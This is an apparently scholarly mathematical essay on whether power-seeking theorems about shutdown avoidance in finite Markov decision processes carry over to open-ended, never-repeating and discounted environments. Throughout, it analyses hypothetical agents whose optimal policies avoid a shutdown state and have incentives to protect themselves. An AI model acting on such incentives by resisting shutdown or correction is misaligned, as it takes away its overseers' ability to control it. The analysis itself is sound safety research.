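# Do power-seeking theorems about recurrent cycles apply to open-ended environments that never repeat?

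## What the farsighted theorems prove about finite environments

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about actions that serve many different goals. They formalize the instrumental convergence thesis, an informal claim that Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) introduced to the study of AI risk. The thesis holds that a few intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, help an intelligent agent achieve almost any final goal. If that is true of future AI systems, a misbehaving one could be hard to switch off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that in a broad class of simplified environments, most goals make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) took the theorems to suggest that an intelligent agent "would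 very probably resist correction".

The theorem most directly relevant to shutdown concerns an agent with unlimited patience, and its proof works by counting the cycles in which such an agent can settle. The physical world, or software that runs for years, may never return to exactly the same state. Whether we can learn anything about them from the theorem depends on how the proof uses cycles.

### States, policies and the long run

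The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. A policy assigns an action to every state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects that number at each step it spends there. Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed and vary the reward function to learn what the best policies for many different goals have in common.

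The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its value, and at γ = 0.99 it keeps about 90 per cent. In the farsighted limit, as γ approaches 1, delay no longer reduces a reward's value.

A policy's visit distribution records how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. Write e(s) for the vector with a 1 in the place of state s and 0 everywhere else. A policy that leads through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on then has the visit distribution

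f(γ) = e(s₀) + γ e(s₁) + γ² e(s₂) + …

and its value is f(γ) · r, where r lists the reward of every state. (In a random environment each term becomes an expectation.) The entries of f(γ) add up to 1/(1−γ), which grows without bound as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1−γ) cures this. The limit of (1−γ) f(γ) as γ approaches 1 is the policy's recurrent state distribution, or RSD: the long-run share of time that it spends in each state. In a deterministic environment an RSD is simply a cycle. An average-optimal policy earns the highest attainable reward per step in the long run, from every starting state. The steps before the agent reaches its cycle have no weight in that average.

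A 1-cycle is a state the agent can stay in by choosing a suitable action. A terminal state, the usual model of shutdown, is a 1-cycle that no action can leave.

The paper's running example has eight states. From the start, the agent can enter a left room, enter a right room, or go to a terminal state ∅, which stands for shutdown. Neither room has a way back to the start. Each has an entrance, where the agent cannot stay, and two other states. In the left room, the agent can stay in L1 or move to L2, but from L2 it must return to L1. In the right room, it can stay in R1, stay in R2, or move between them.

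In the left room, an agent that alternates between L1 and L2, starting from L1, has the visit distribution (e(L1) + γ e(L2)) / (1−γ²). Multiplying by (1−γ) gives (e(L1) + γ e(L2)) / (1+γ), which tends to half the time in each state as γ approaches 1. From the start, the agent can reach six RSDs. The last column gives the chance, calculated by direct integration, that each is average-optimal when every state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

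| RSD | Long-run behaviour | Dominated? | Chance of being average-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| e(∅) | shut down | no | 23.5% |
| e(L1) | stay in L1 | no | 20.0% |
| ½(e(L1) + e(L2)) | alternate in the left room | no | 9.4% |
| e(R1) | stay in R1 | no | 23.5% |
| e(R2) | stay in R2 | no | 23.5% |
| ½(e(R1) + e(R2)) | alternate in the right room | yes | 0% |

Alternating in the right room is dominated, meaning that no reward function makes it strictly better than every other option, because the average of two rewards never exceeds the larger one. Alternating in the left room can be strictly best, because the agent cannot stay in L2 and has no better way to collect a high reward there. When the options are grouped by first move, the right room is best about 47 per cent of the time, the left room 29 per cent, and shutdown under 24 per cent.

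### Copies, orbits and "most"

These percentages depend on one way of drawing rewards. Some reward functions favour shutdown (such as 1 for ∅ and 0 for everything else), and some probability distributions make such functions likely. Turner and colleagues avoid relying on one distribution by comparing each reward function with its own rearrangements.

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by reassigning its rewards among the states. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a critical study by a philosopher, gives an example in which shutdown has a reward of 3, L1 and L2 have 2 each, R1 and R2 have 1 each, and the start and the two entrances have 0. An agent with these rewards shuts down. It goes right if the 3 is swapped with one of the 1s, and left if the 3 is swapped with one of the 2s. These eight rewards have 1,680 distinct arrangements.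 In the farsighted limit, shutdown is the only best ending in 321 of them, ties for best in 149, and is strictly worse than another ending in 1,210.

"Most" means at least half of the orbit members that are not tied. In this orbit, 79 per cent of those members favour an ending other than shutdown. The theorems require at least half in every orbit, whatever the starting reward function. The definition also extends to probability distributions over reward functions. If each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution (IID reward), reassigning rewards among states leaves the distribution unchanged, so the orbit has a single member and a "most" statement becomes an ordinary inequality between probabilities.

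The count gives every rearrangement equal weight. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others to occur in practice. Thorstad objects on this basis that an agent with shutdown-seeking values may not have been close to having the rearranged ones. The theorems are still mathematically valid, but the objection means that "most reward functions" should not be read as "most agents that somebody will build".

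Finally, one set of options contains a "copy" of another if swapping state labels in pairs turns the second set into part of the first. For example, the two 1-cycles of the right room contain a copy of the single option "shut down", because swapping ∅ with R1 turns e(∅) into e(R1).

### Why the larger set of cycles cannot lose

Theorem 6.13 of the paper compares two sets of recurrent state distributions, D and D′, that the agent can reach from the same state. If D contains a copy of D′, and the cycles in D and D′ share no state with any non-dominated cycle outside the two sets, then for most reward functions D is at least as likely as D′ to contain an average-optimal cycle. The reverse does not hold if D also contains a non-dominated cycle beyond the copy.

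The proof works by relabelling states. It starts with a reward function under which some cycle in D′ has the highest average reward, say 5 per step, and every cycle in D has a lower average. It then swaps rewards between the states that D′ visits and their counterparts in D.

- The cycle that earned 5 has a counterpart in D, and that counterpart now earns 5.
- The cycles in D′ now earn what their counterparts in D earned before, which was less than 5.
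- Cycles outside both sets share no state with them, so their averages stay as they were, at 5 or below.

D therefore contains an optimal cycle after the swap, and D′ does not. Repeating the swap restores the original rewards, so different reward functions have different partners. Every reward function that favours D′ thus has its own partner that favours D. Turner and colleagues compare the count to a vote, in which D gets at least as many votes as D′.

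The theorem is false without the condition about shared states. In the running example, {stay in L1} contains a copy of {stay in R1} because swapping the two labels turns one into the other. If that were enough, L1 would have to be average-optimal at least as often as R1, but the table shows 20 per cent for L1 and 23.5 per cent for R1. The inequality fails because the left room's alternation also uses L1. A higher reward in L1 also raises the alternation's average, so a swap that moves reward into L1 can make a cycle outside both sets optimal.

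Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single 1-cycle and the set of all other reachable RSDs. No reachable RSD lies outside these two sets, so the condition about shared states holds trivially, and one other 1-cycle is enough to provide the copy. Average-optimal policies therefore tend not to end up in any given 1-cycle. The result covers so many environments because it requires almost no symmetry beyond a second 1-cycle.

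Suppose the agent can reach one shutdown state and n other states in which it can stay, with no other cycles, and suppose rewards are IID and continuous. An average-optimal agent goes to whichever of the n + 1 states has the highest reward. Ties have probability zero because the rewards are continuous, and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward because the rewards are IID. Shutdown is therefore average-optimal with probability 1/(n+1), whatever the shape of the reward distribution. That is one half for n = 1, one tenth for n = 9 and one in a thousand for n = 999. The theorem for arbitrary orbits gives a weaker guarantee, because "most" means only at least half. Turner and colleagues left open whether an environment with a million suitable relabellings has a stronger tendency than an environment with one, and Turner's dissertation later added lower bounds that grow with the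 number of options.

The corollary concerns where an agent stays. A robot that can idle on any spot in a room tends not to stay at the exact centre forever, but it may well cross the centre on its way elsewhere. An agent that enters a terminal state, however, can reach no other cycle, so an agent whose best cycle lies elsewhere has to avoid that state altogether. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a terminal "game over" state that displays the final configuration. In their example, going left means immediate death, while other directions leave thousands of RSDs within reach. Going left is therefore not average-optimal for most reward functions on the game's states. These reward functions are arbitrary and unrelated to the game's score. The number of reachable RSDs also depends on what the model treats as a separate state.

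The theorem also covers choices between two live branches if they form a fork in the road. This means that the two actions lead to disjoint sets of RSDs, and the first set contains a copy of the second. Suppose two doors lock behind the agent, one leading to ten places to stop and the other to three. With IID continuous rewards, choosing the first door is average-optimal with probability 10/13. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible, and that regular layouts, such as several similar rooms, help to supply the matching sets of cycles.

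### Power, and results for every discount rate

Power itself still needs a definition. The paper measures it as the average, over a distribution of reward functions, of what an optimal agent could earn from a state:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of the best policy and R(s) is the reward of the current state. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the factor in front keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1. With uniform rewards, ∅ has a POWER of 1/2, the expected value of one draw, and R1 has 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. L1 has 7/12 in the farsighted limit. At γ = 1, only the reachable RSDs matter. By Proposition 6.12, if a state's RSDs contain a copy of another state's non-dominated RSDs, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward distributions.

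A move can lead to a state with more POWER and still be less likely to be optimal. In Appendix B of the paper, an agent can go north or north-east. From the northern state it can reach every final cycle available from the north-eastern state, and others too. With uniform rewards, the northern state's POWER is 3/4 and the north-eastern state's is 2/3, yet going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, and going north-east with probability 2/3. For most reward functions the northern state is a detour. POWER is an average, so occasional large gains from extra options raise it, while optimality probability measures only how often a move is best. Theorem 6.13 identifies which final cycles are more likely to be optimal, but it doesn't determine which move is, because the two moves lead to overlapping sets of cycles.

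Two further results cover the route, and they hold at every γ from 0 to 1. Under Proposition 6.6, a state has at least as much POWER as another, for most reward distributions, if its visit distributions contain a copy of the other state's non-dominated ones. Under Proposition 6.9, an action tends to be optimal over another if the visit distributions that begin with it contain a copy of those that begin with the other. The agent must also have no way into either branch except through this choice; otherwise it could take one action, come back and take the other. Going right rather than left in the running example meets all these conditions, because everything an agent can do in the left room has a step-by-step match in the right room, where it can also stay in R2.

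Results about visit distributions require a much stricter symmetry than results about RSDs, because a copy has to match whole journeys, including how long each stage lasts, rather than only destinations. Turner and colleagues call the required symmetries hard to satisfy.

Shutdown in the running example already fails the test. Thorstad takes the discounted result to rank right above left and left above shutdown at every discount rate, but only the first comparison is sound. An agent that enters ∅ stays there from its first step onward, while an agent that enters a room must first pass through an entrance where it cannot stay, so no relabelling of states turns one path into the other. A reward function with −1 on one state and 0 elsewhere provides a counterexample at any γ strictly between 0 and 1. Shutdown beats going left if the −1 is on the left entrance or L1, and going left beats shutdown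 if it is on ∅. No other placement favours left over shutdown, so more reward functions in that orbit favour shutdown than favour left. The tendency to avoid shutdown by going left holds for every orbit only in the farsighted limit, where the effect of passing through the entrance vanishes.

The farsighted result thus carries the weight of the shutdown argument, and it rests on several assumptions. In *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a post from 2020, Turner listed those behind an earlier version. He had by then extended the work to random transitions and discounting, but still assumed an optimal agent in a finite and fully observable environment. The published theorem dropped the requirement of IID reward and kept these:

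- **Finite:** the environment has a fixed, finite set of states.
- **Fully observed:** the agent always knows which state it is in.
- **Stationary:** the transition probabilities never change over time.
- **Exactly symmetric:** the copy must be exact. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness can spoil it, and they leave "almost similar" sets of RSDs to future work.
- **Optimal:** the agent follows a best policy for its reward function, which trained systems rarely do, though the authors expect their key conclusions to generalize.
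- **Farsighted:** the agent maximizes average reward. POWER changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so a strict advantage in POWER survives slight discounting, but the paper proves no such link for the probability that an action is optimal.

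## Why a finite world guarantees cycles, and what happens when states never repeat

Of these assumptions, the finite set of states guarantees cycles. In a deterministic environment with eight states, an agent that takes eight steps has made nine visits, counting its starting state, so it must have visited at least one state twice. Under a fixed policy, the agent takes the same action on both visits and moves to the same next state, so the sequence between the two visits repeats forever.

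Chance changes this only slightly. Under a fixed policy, a random environment becomes a Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. A state is recurrent if the process is certain to return to it, and transient if there is some chance that it never will. The states of a finite chain split into separate recurrent classes and a set of transient states, a standard result that *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses in its proofs. The process eventually enters one of the recurrent classes and stays there. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes a robot in a building where mail can arrive but nothing can remove it, so every state without mail is transient. In the example with two rooms, the start and both entrances are transient under every policy.

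In a finite world, at least one state has to be recurrent. An agent visits a transient state only a finite number of times on average, so that state's entry in the visit distribution (1−γ) f(γ) tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. But the entries always add up to 1, and finitely many numbers that add up to 1 cannot all tend to 0. Some states must therefore keep positive weight in the limit, and the RSD lists these limiting weights.

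### Adding a clock

If the state includes the time, an agent in state s at time t is in the combined state (s, t). Its next combined state has the form (s′, t+1). Because the time always increases, the agent visits each combined state at most once.

The entry for (s, t) in the visit distribution is γᵗ times the probability of being in s at time t. This is at most 1, so multiplying it by (1−γ) gives a value that goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. For every γ below 1, the normalized entries add up to 1, but the weight spreads over more time steps as γ increases. The first hundred steps have 63 per cent of the weight at γ = 0.99 and 1 per cent at γ = 0.9999. Every policy therefore has the same limit, a vector of zeros, which is not a distribution, so there are no RSDs to count.

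Adding a clock to the state is also the standard way to handle a nonstationary environment, whose rules change over time. Boutilier and colleagues represent a nonstationary chain over T stages by T transition matrices, one for each step, whereas a stationary chain needs only one. With the time in the state, the single rule "at time t, use matrix t" covers all of them. The enlarged process is stationary, but if the changes never end, it has infinitely many states. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats such endlessly changing environments as the general case and stationary ones as a special case. The power-seeking theorems require an environment that is both finite and stationary, so they don't cover the enlarged process when it is infinite.

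There are harmless exceptions. If the rules follow a yearly cycle, a clock with twelve monthly readings may be enough, and the state set stays finite. Limited memory does no damage either. If the next state depends on the last k states, Boutilier and colleagues note, a larger Markov model can hold all k of them, and a finite environment has only finitely many such combinations. (An unlimited record of past actions is another matter, and a later section takes it up.)

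The clock also affects how shutdown is counted. If the clock keeps running after shutdown, (∅, 5) leads to (∅, 6), so shutdown is no longer a 1-cycle. If the clock stops, each possible shutdown time has its own terminal state, and these are the only cycles in the environment. Counting cycles could then at most compare shutting down now with shutting down later, because staying on forever involves no cycle.

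### Average reward without an RSD

In a finite environment, a policy's average reward is the sum of each state's reward weighted by the policy's recurrent state distribution (RSD). If the state includes a clock, no state repeats, and that sum is zero for every policy. But an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step still averages 1, so average reward can exist without an RSD to determine it.

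The long-run average reward can also fail to exist. *Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, gives an example with two states, one with a reward of 2 per step and the other with −2. The agent spends 1 step in the first state, 3 in the second, 9 in the first, 27 in the second and so on, so its running average keeps swinging between about 1 and about −1. In the original two-state environment, the agent needs to count steps to do this, so its policy is outside the class that Turner and colleagues consider, where the action depends only on the state. If the state includes the step count, the policy belongs to that class.

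Sometimes the best policy never settles into a cycle. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (Xia, Guo and Cao, 2020) describes an agent that moves through states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent incurs a penalty of 1/i for each step it stays in state i, and no penalty for moving to the next state. Moving on forever is therefore average-optimal, but the agent visits each state only once, so a count of cycles would leave out this policy.

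### An agent that should always stop later

More often, no best policy exists. In an example from the IISc lecture, an agent at state n either moves to state n+1 for no reward or stops and earns 1 − 1/n per step forever. Stopping at state 10 gives an average reward of 0.9 per step, and stopping at state 100 gives 0.99. Stopping one state later is always better, but never stopping earns 0. Policies can therefore get arbitrarily close to an average of 1, but none can reach it, even by randomizing or using the history of past states and actions.

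Discounting makes the choice definite. An agent that starts at state 1, collects nothing in states 1 to n and then stops has the value

γⁿ (1 − 1/n) / (1−γ).

Waiting one more step multiplies this by γn²/(n²−1), which is greater than 1 exactly when n < 1/√(1−γ). The agent should therefore move on until n reaches 1/√(1−γ) and then stop. (At the discount rates below, stopping one state later is equally good.)

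| γ | Best stopping point | Value × (1−γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.81 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000 | 0.998 |

As γ approaches 1, the normalized value approaches 1. But at any given state, a sufficiently patient agent moves on, so the policies converge to one that moves on at every state and earns 0. Each agent in the sequence does nearly as well as possible in the long run, but the limiting policy is tied for worst with stopping at state 1, which also earns 0.

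In a finite MDP, the set of optimal policies stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues show that a policy's value in such an MDP is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, whose degree is at most the number of states. As γ increases, any two policies can therefore swap rank only finitely many times, and there are finitely many policies to compare. In the stopping example, by contrast, the best stopping point shifts at γ = 1 − 1/n² for every n from 2 upwards, so it never settles.

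Random rewards cause the same problem as the rewards 1 − 1/n. Suppose the reward for stopping at each n, and the reward for each state along the way, is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The infinitely many stopping rewards come arbitrarily close to 1, but with probability 1 none equals it. An agent that never stops averages one half. Almost every reward function drawn this way therefore has no average-optimal policy, so no set of cycles contains an optimal one and Theorem 6.13 has nothing to compare. An agent content with near-optimal results would still usually carry on past the first state, because stopping there has only a 1 per cent chance of averaging within 0.01 of 1. But the theorem does not cover approximate optimality.

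The word "most" is also a problem when there are infinitely many states, because it compares how many orbit members favour each branch. A reward function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest then has infinitely many orbit members, one for each state that could receive the 1. If two branches each contain infinitely many stopping points, infinitely many members favour each branch. The two infinities are the same size, even if one branch has ten stopping points for every one in the other.

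### What standard theory requires instead

These failures are familiar in the theory of MDPs. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Paliichuk (2024) state in *Average-Cost MDPs with Infinite State and Action Sets* that an average-optimal policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions, but may not exist when either set is infinite. Xia and colleagues work through a counterexample from Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook that differs from the stopping example only in that the agent may stay in state n for a while and then move on. The agent can now reach an average of 1 by staying n times in state n before leaving, but it has to remember how long it has been there. It can also reach 1 without memory, by leaving state n with probability 1/n at each step. A policy that uses neither memory nor chance always takes the same action in the same state, so it either stays somewhere for ever and earns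 less than 1, or never stays and earns 0. In a finite MDP, neither memory nor chance improves the best average, which is why Turner and colleagues could leave both out.

The optimal policy in the farsighted limit can also differ from the one that maximizes average reward. In a finite MDP, an agent with γ close enough to 1 behaves like one that maximizes average reward. *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models* (Ross, 1967) describes an environment where this is false for every γ below 1. The agent incurs a cost of 1 per step until it chooses to switch. If it switches at step n, it incurs no cost for n steps and then a cost of 2 per step forever. Switching at any step gives a long-run average cost of 2, compared with 1 for never switching, so an average-optimal agent never switches. A discounting agent does better by switching than by never switching once γⁿ is below one half,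 because the later costs are then discounted so heavily that the cost-free steps outweigh them. At γ = 0.9999, that happens after about 6,900 steps. For every γ below 1, the optimal policy therefore has twice the lowest possible long-run average cost. *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming* (Flynn, 1974) gives an environment with countably many states where a single policy is optimal at every γ sufficiently close to 1 but is not average-optimal.

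In an infinite environment, assuming that the agent is very patient is different from assuming that it maximizes average reward, so anyone making an argument about shutdown has to choose between the two assumptions.

Mathematicians have found conditions that guarantee an average-optimal policy exists. Ross proved that one exists, as a limit of discounted-optimal policies, if there is a single state that those policies reach within a bounded average time from every starting state. This condition requires states to repeat, so an environment whose state includes a running clock cannot meet it. Feinberg and colleagues study more general conditions that do not require any state to repeat. Roughly, for each starting state, the reward lost by starting there instead of in the best state must stay bounded as γ approaches 1. The free walk along the line meets this requirement because every starting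 state is equally good. The stopping example does not, because the loss grows roughly as 2/√(1−γ). At γ = 0.9999, an agent that starts at state 1 is about 199 units of reward worse off than one that has already stopped very far along. Some environments without repetition do have average-optimal policies, but this has to be shown case by case, and even then there may be no cycles to count.

### With a deadline, final states replace cycles

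The theorem can still apply if the process ends at a fixed time T. With a clock that runs from 0 to T, there are finitely many combined states (s, t), and every path ends in one of the form (s, T). If the model treats these final states as terminal, each is a 1-cycle, meaning it leads only back to itself. In a deterministic environment these are the only cycles, so counting cycles is the same as counting final states.

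All the conditions of Theorem 6.13 are then easy to check. No two cycles share a state, so the condition about overlap always holds. One set of final states contains a copy of another whenever it is at least as large, because swapping labels one for one turns the smaller set into part of the larger. If two actions lead to separate sets of final states, the one with more of them is average-optimal for most reward functions. (In a random environment an RSD is a probability distribution over final states, and a copy has to match the probabilities too.)

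With a deadline, the answers can differ from those for an unlimited future. If the two-room example ends after ten steps, the agent can finish in L1, L2, R1, R2 or ∅, and with IID continuous rewards each is the best final state with probability one fifth. The left and right rooms therefore get 40 per cent each, and shutdown gets 20 per cent. Without the deadline and with uniform rewards, left had 29 per cent, right 47 and shutdown just under 24. The left room gains because L2, where the agent can never stay, is now as likely as any other state to be the best place to finish.

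Average reward here counts only the final state, as if the agent stayed in it forever, so it suits goals about final outcomes. If rewards along the way also matter, we need a result for discounted reward, which requires one branch to match the other step by step. Shutdown failed this test earlier because an agent has to pass through an entrance to get into a room. It passes once each state includes the time, because the path (∅, 1), (∅, 2), …, (∅, 10) then consists of ten different states. Swapping each of them with the state that a path into the left room occupies at the same time gives an exact copy. By Proposition 6.9, going left then tends to be optimal over shutdown at every discount rate.

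This stronger result comes from a change in what counts as a goal. The swaps rearrange rewards across times as well as places, so most members of an orbit assign quite different rewards to L1 at step 5 and at step 6. The earlier counterexample put a reward of −1 on one state. With a clock, that state has a reward of −1 at every time, and nearly all rearrangements scatter those penalties over different states at different times. Few goals that people describe depend on time in this way. Merging clock states that are equivalent under a goal removes the dependence but also restores the original symmetry requirements.

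If the agent in the stopping example has to stop by state T, an optimal policy exists again, which is to stop at T. But the best stopping point then depends on the deadline. It is state 100 for a deadline of 100 and state 1,000 for a deadline of 1,000, and no stopping point is best for all sufficiently late deadlines. If the rewards are IID and continuous instead of 1 − 1/n, stopping at once is best with probability 1/T.

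## Discounting, accidents and unavoidable endings

A discount rate γ below 1 gives the distant future almost no weight, which removes many of the difficulties of an infinite environment. Discounting is also more realistic than infinite farsightedness, which Turner called "a pretty unrealistic assumption" in *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*. But the farsighted theorem does not always describe, even roughly, an agent whose γ is close to 1. How close γ must be depends on the environment, and in some environments no γ below 1 is close enough.

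### How far ahead a discounting agent looks

Suppose an agent can earn 0.9 per step from now on, or take a detour of L steps that earns nothing and then earn 1 per step forever. The first option is worth 0.9/(1−γ) and the second γᴸ/(1−γ), so the detour is better only if γᴸ exceeds 0.9. This requires γ to be above about 0.9895 for L = 10, about 0.99989 for L = 1,000, and about 0.9999999 for L = 1,000,000. An agent that maximizes average reward takes every such detour. If useful detours can be arbitrarily long, an agent with any fixed γ below 1 rejects some of them.

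*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an agent's effective horizon as the number of steps that contain all but a small share ε of the total discount weight. With a constant discount factor γ, this is log ε / log γ, rounded up. For ε = 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps at γ = 0.99 and 46,050 steps at γ = 0.9999. A common shorthand for the horizon is 1/(1−γ), the number of steps after which a reward keeps about 37 per cent of its value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that, near γ = 1, the number of steps an agent has to look ahead when planning grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ).

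### How close to 1 is close enough

In a finite environment with a fixed reward function, the set of optimal policies stops changing once γ passes some threshold below 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) calls this threshold the Blackwell discount factor. Above it, every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal (a concept David Blackwell introduced in 1962), meaning that it is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, and therefore also average-optimal.

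The threshold can be extremely high. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) cites a bound by Zwick and Paterson for deterministic environments with n states and whole-number rewards between −W and W. If γ is above 1 − 1/(8Wn³), every optimal policy is also average-optimal. The 1,000-step detour has about 1,000 states, and its rewards become whole numbers when multiplied by 10. The bound then guarantees average-optimality only for horizons above about 80 billion steps, although 9,500 are enough. The bound is so high because it has to hold for the worst environment of that size. Blackwell optimality in a random environment can require a far longer horizon. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites examples in which the required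 horizon is of the order of 2^(n/3), or about 10³⁰ steps for 300 states.

Without a restriction such as whole-number rewards, no general bound on γ exists. If an agent can either earn 1−δ per step now or wait one step and then earn 1 per step, it should wait only if γ is above 1−δ. Under a continuous reward distribution, δ can be arbitrarily small, so even in a tiny environment no single γ is close enough to 1 for every reward function. We can only ask how many reward functions a given γ is close enough for.

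### The order of the limits

Suppose an agent can either shut down at once or enter a corridor of L states. It cannot stop in the corridor or turn back, but at the end it can choose any of 999 places to stay. All rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

Multiplied by 1−γ, the value of shutting down is a single draw. The value of entering the corridor is a weighted average, in which the corridor's rewards have total weight 1−γᴸ and the best of the 999 places has weight γᴸ. The corridor's rewards average 0.5, and the best of 999 draws averages 0.999. A uniform draw exceeds an independent number between 0 and 1 with a probability of one minus that number's mean, so shutdown is optimal with probability

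½ (1−γᴸ) + γᴸ/1000.

| Corridor length L | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 31.7% | 4.8% | 0.15% |
| 100,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 4.8% |

If the environment stays fixed and γ rises, each row approaches 0.1 per cent, the chance that the farsighted theory gives for 1,000 places to stay. If γ stays fixed and the corridor grows, each column approaches 50 per cent, and the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears. The theorem is about the first limit, but an argument about a vast world and an agent with some particular γ depends on the second.

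A vast environment does not have to remove the tendency, however, because a discounting agent's reason to stay active depends on what it can reach within its horizon. The corridor removes the tendency only because it delays every alternative to shutdown. If nine of the 999 places were one step away, as shutdown is, shutdown would be optimal at most 10 per cent of the time, however long the corridor was.

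Gaubert and colleagues cite work that supports this. It shows that if an agent can get from any state to any other within about H steps, a discount factor of γ = 1 − ε/H is enough to come within ε of the best average reward, however many states there are. But the result requires that the agent can return to earlier states, which it cannot do from a terminal shutdown state.

### What the paper proves near γ = 1

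Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is Lipschitz continuous in γ, meaning its rate of change is bounded, so a strict advantage in POWER at γ = 1 survives slight discounting. But the bound in their proof depends on the sum of the absolute rewards over all states, so it generally loosens as the environment grows. In the corridor example, the first corridor state has a POWER of 0.999 at γ = 1 for every L, but about 0.5 at γ = 0.999 and L = 100,000.

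"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that the probability that an action is optimal approaches a limit as γ approaches 1, but leaves to future work whether this limit equals the probability in Theorem 6.13. It explicitly conjectures, but does not prove, that optimal policies with γ near 1 tend to seek power by accumulating resources.

In a finite environment with continuously distributed rewards, two different RSDs have the same average reward with probability zero, so almost every reward function has a single best RSD. An agent with such a reward function ends up in that RSD if it is patient enough, so the two probabilities agree in the limit.

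The argument fails for individual reward functions that produce ties. In the earlier counterexample with −1 on the left entrance, going left ties with shutting down on average reward, but shutting down is better at every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

### Accidents shorten the horizon

Even an extremely patient agent may have a short horizon. If an accident sends it to a permanent dead state with probability p at every step, it is still active after t steps with probability (1−p)ᵗ. When rewards are measured relative to the dead state's reward, the expected reward at step t is therefore multiplied by (1−p)ᵗ as well as γᵗ. The agent then ranks policies as if there were no accidents and its discount rate were γ(1−p). With p = 0.001, its horizon is about 1,000 steps even if γ is almost 1.

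Under every policy the agent reaches the dead state with probability 1 and stays there, so the dead state is the only RSD and every policy is average-optimal. Corollary 6.14 does not apply because it needs a second 1-cycle. In every state, POWER at γ = 1 equals the expected reward of the dead state. The same results hold when the risk varies if the environment is finite and every action in every state where the agent is active carries some risk, because the smallest of these risks is then above zero.

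The result changes if deliberate shutdown leads to a separate terminal state where accidents cannot happen. The environment then has two 1-cycles, and with IID continuous rewards each is average-optimal with probability 1/2. Adding 999 other places to stay does not change these probabilities, because accidents prevent the agent from staying in any of them forever.

An agent can escape this if it can reduce the risk fast enough. Suppose the risk at step k is 1/k², starting from k = 2. The chance of surviving step k is

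1 − 1/k² = (k−1)(k+1)/k².

Multiplying these chances together gives a chance of (n+1)/(2n) of surviving through step n. This is 75 per cent at n = 2 and 55 per cent at n = 10, and it approaches one half as n grows. If the risk falls only as 1/k, the chance of surviving is 1/n, which approaches zero. In general, with independent risks below 1, an agent has some chance of surviving forever exactly when the risks add up to a finite number.

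An agent that earns 1 per step while active and 0 once dead has an expected long-run average reward of 1/2 if its risks are 1/k², and 0 if they are 1/k. For this goal, average reward strongly favours the safer policy. This gives the agent an incentive to protect itself, but the incentive depends on survival probabilities, not on the number of cycles. Risks that keep falling without reaching zero also require infinitely many states, so the finite theorem doesn't cover them.

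### Ranking policies that end the same way

Unlike average reward, Blackwell optimality depends on the rewards an agent receives before it reaches its final state. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, an agent chooses among three paths that all end in the same absorbing state with a reward of 0. The first gives 1 immediately. The second gives 0, then 6, then −8, and the third gives 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. All three have a long-run average of 0, so all are average-optimal. Their discounted values are 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². As γ approaches 1, these approach 1, −2 and 8/9, so only the first path is Blackwell-optimal.

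The second path is still the best one for γ between 1/4 and 1/2. Grand-Clément and Petrik also construct environments in which two policies swap rank any chosen number of times as γ increases, so the policy that does better at one discount rate may not do better at a higher one. Setting γ as high as possible is not a safe fix in practice either. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that with finite numerical precision, a γ too close to 1 may fail to single out the Blackwell-optimal policies.

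With accidents, a Blackwell-optimal agent maximizes the total reward it expects before the accident, measured relative to the reward of the terminal state. Suppose the accident risk p is 0.001 per step, both in the corridor and at the places to stay, and that accidents and deliberate shutdown lead to the same terminal state. Choosing between the corridor and shutdown is then the same problem as before with 1−p in place of γ, so the table's first column applies. Shutdown is Blackwell-optimal with probability 0.6 per cent for a corridor of 10 steps and 50 per cent for one of 100,000. Every policy is average-optimal because they all end in the same state, but staying active is still Blackwell-optimal for most goals when good options are near.

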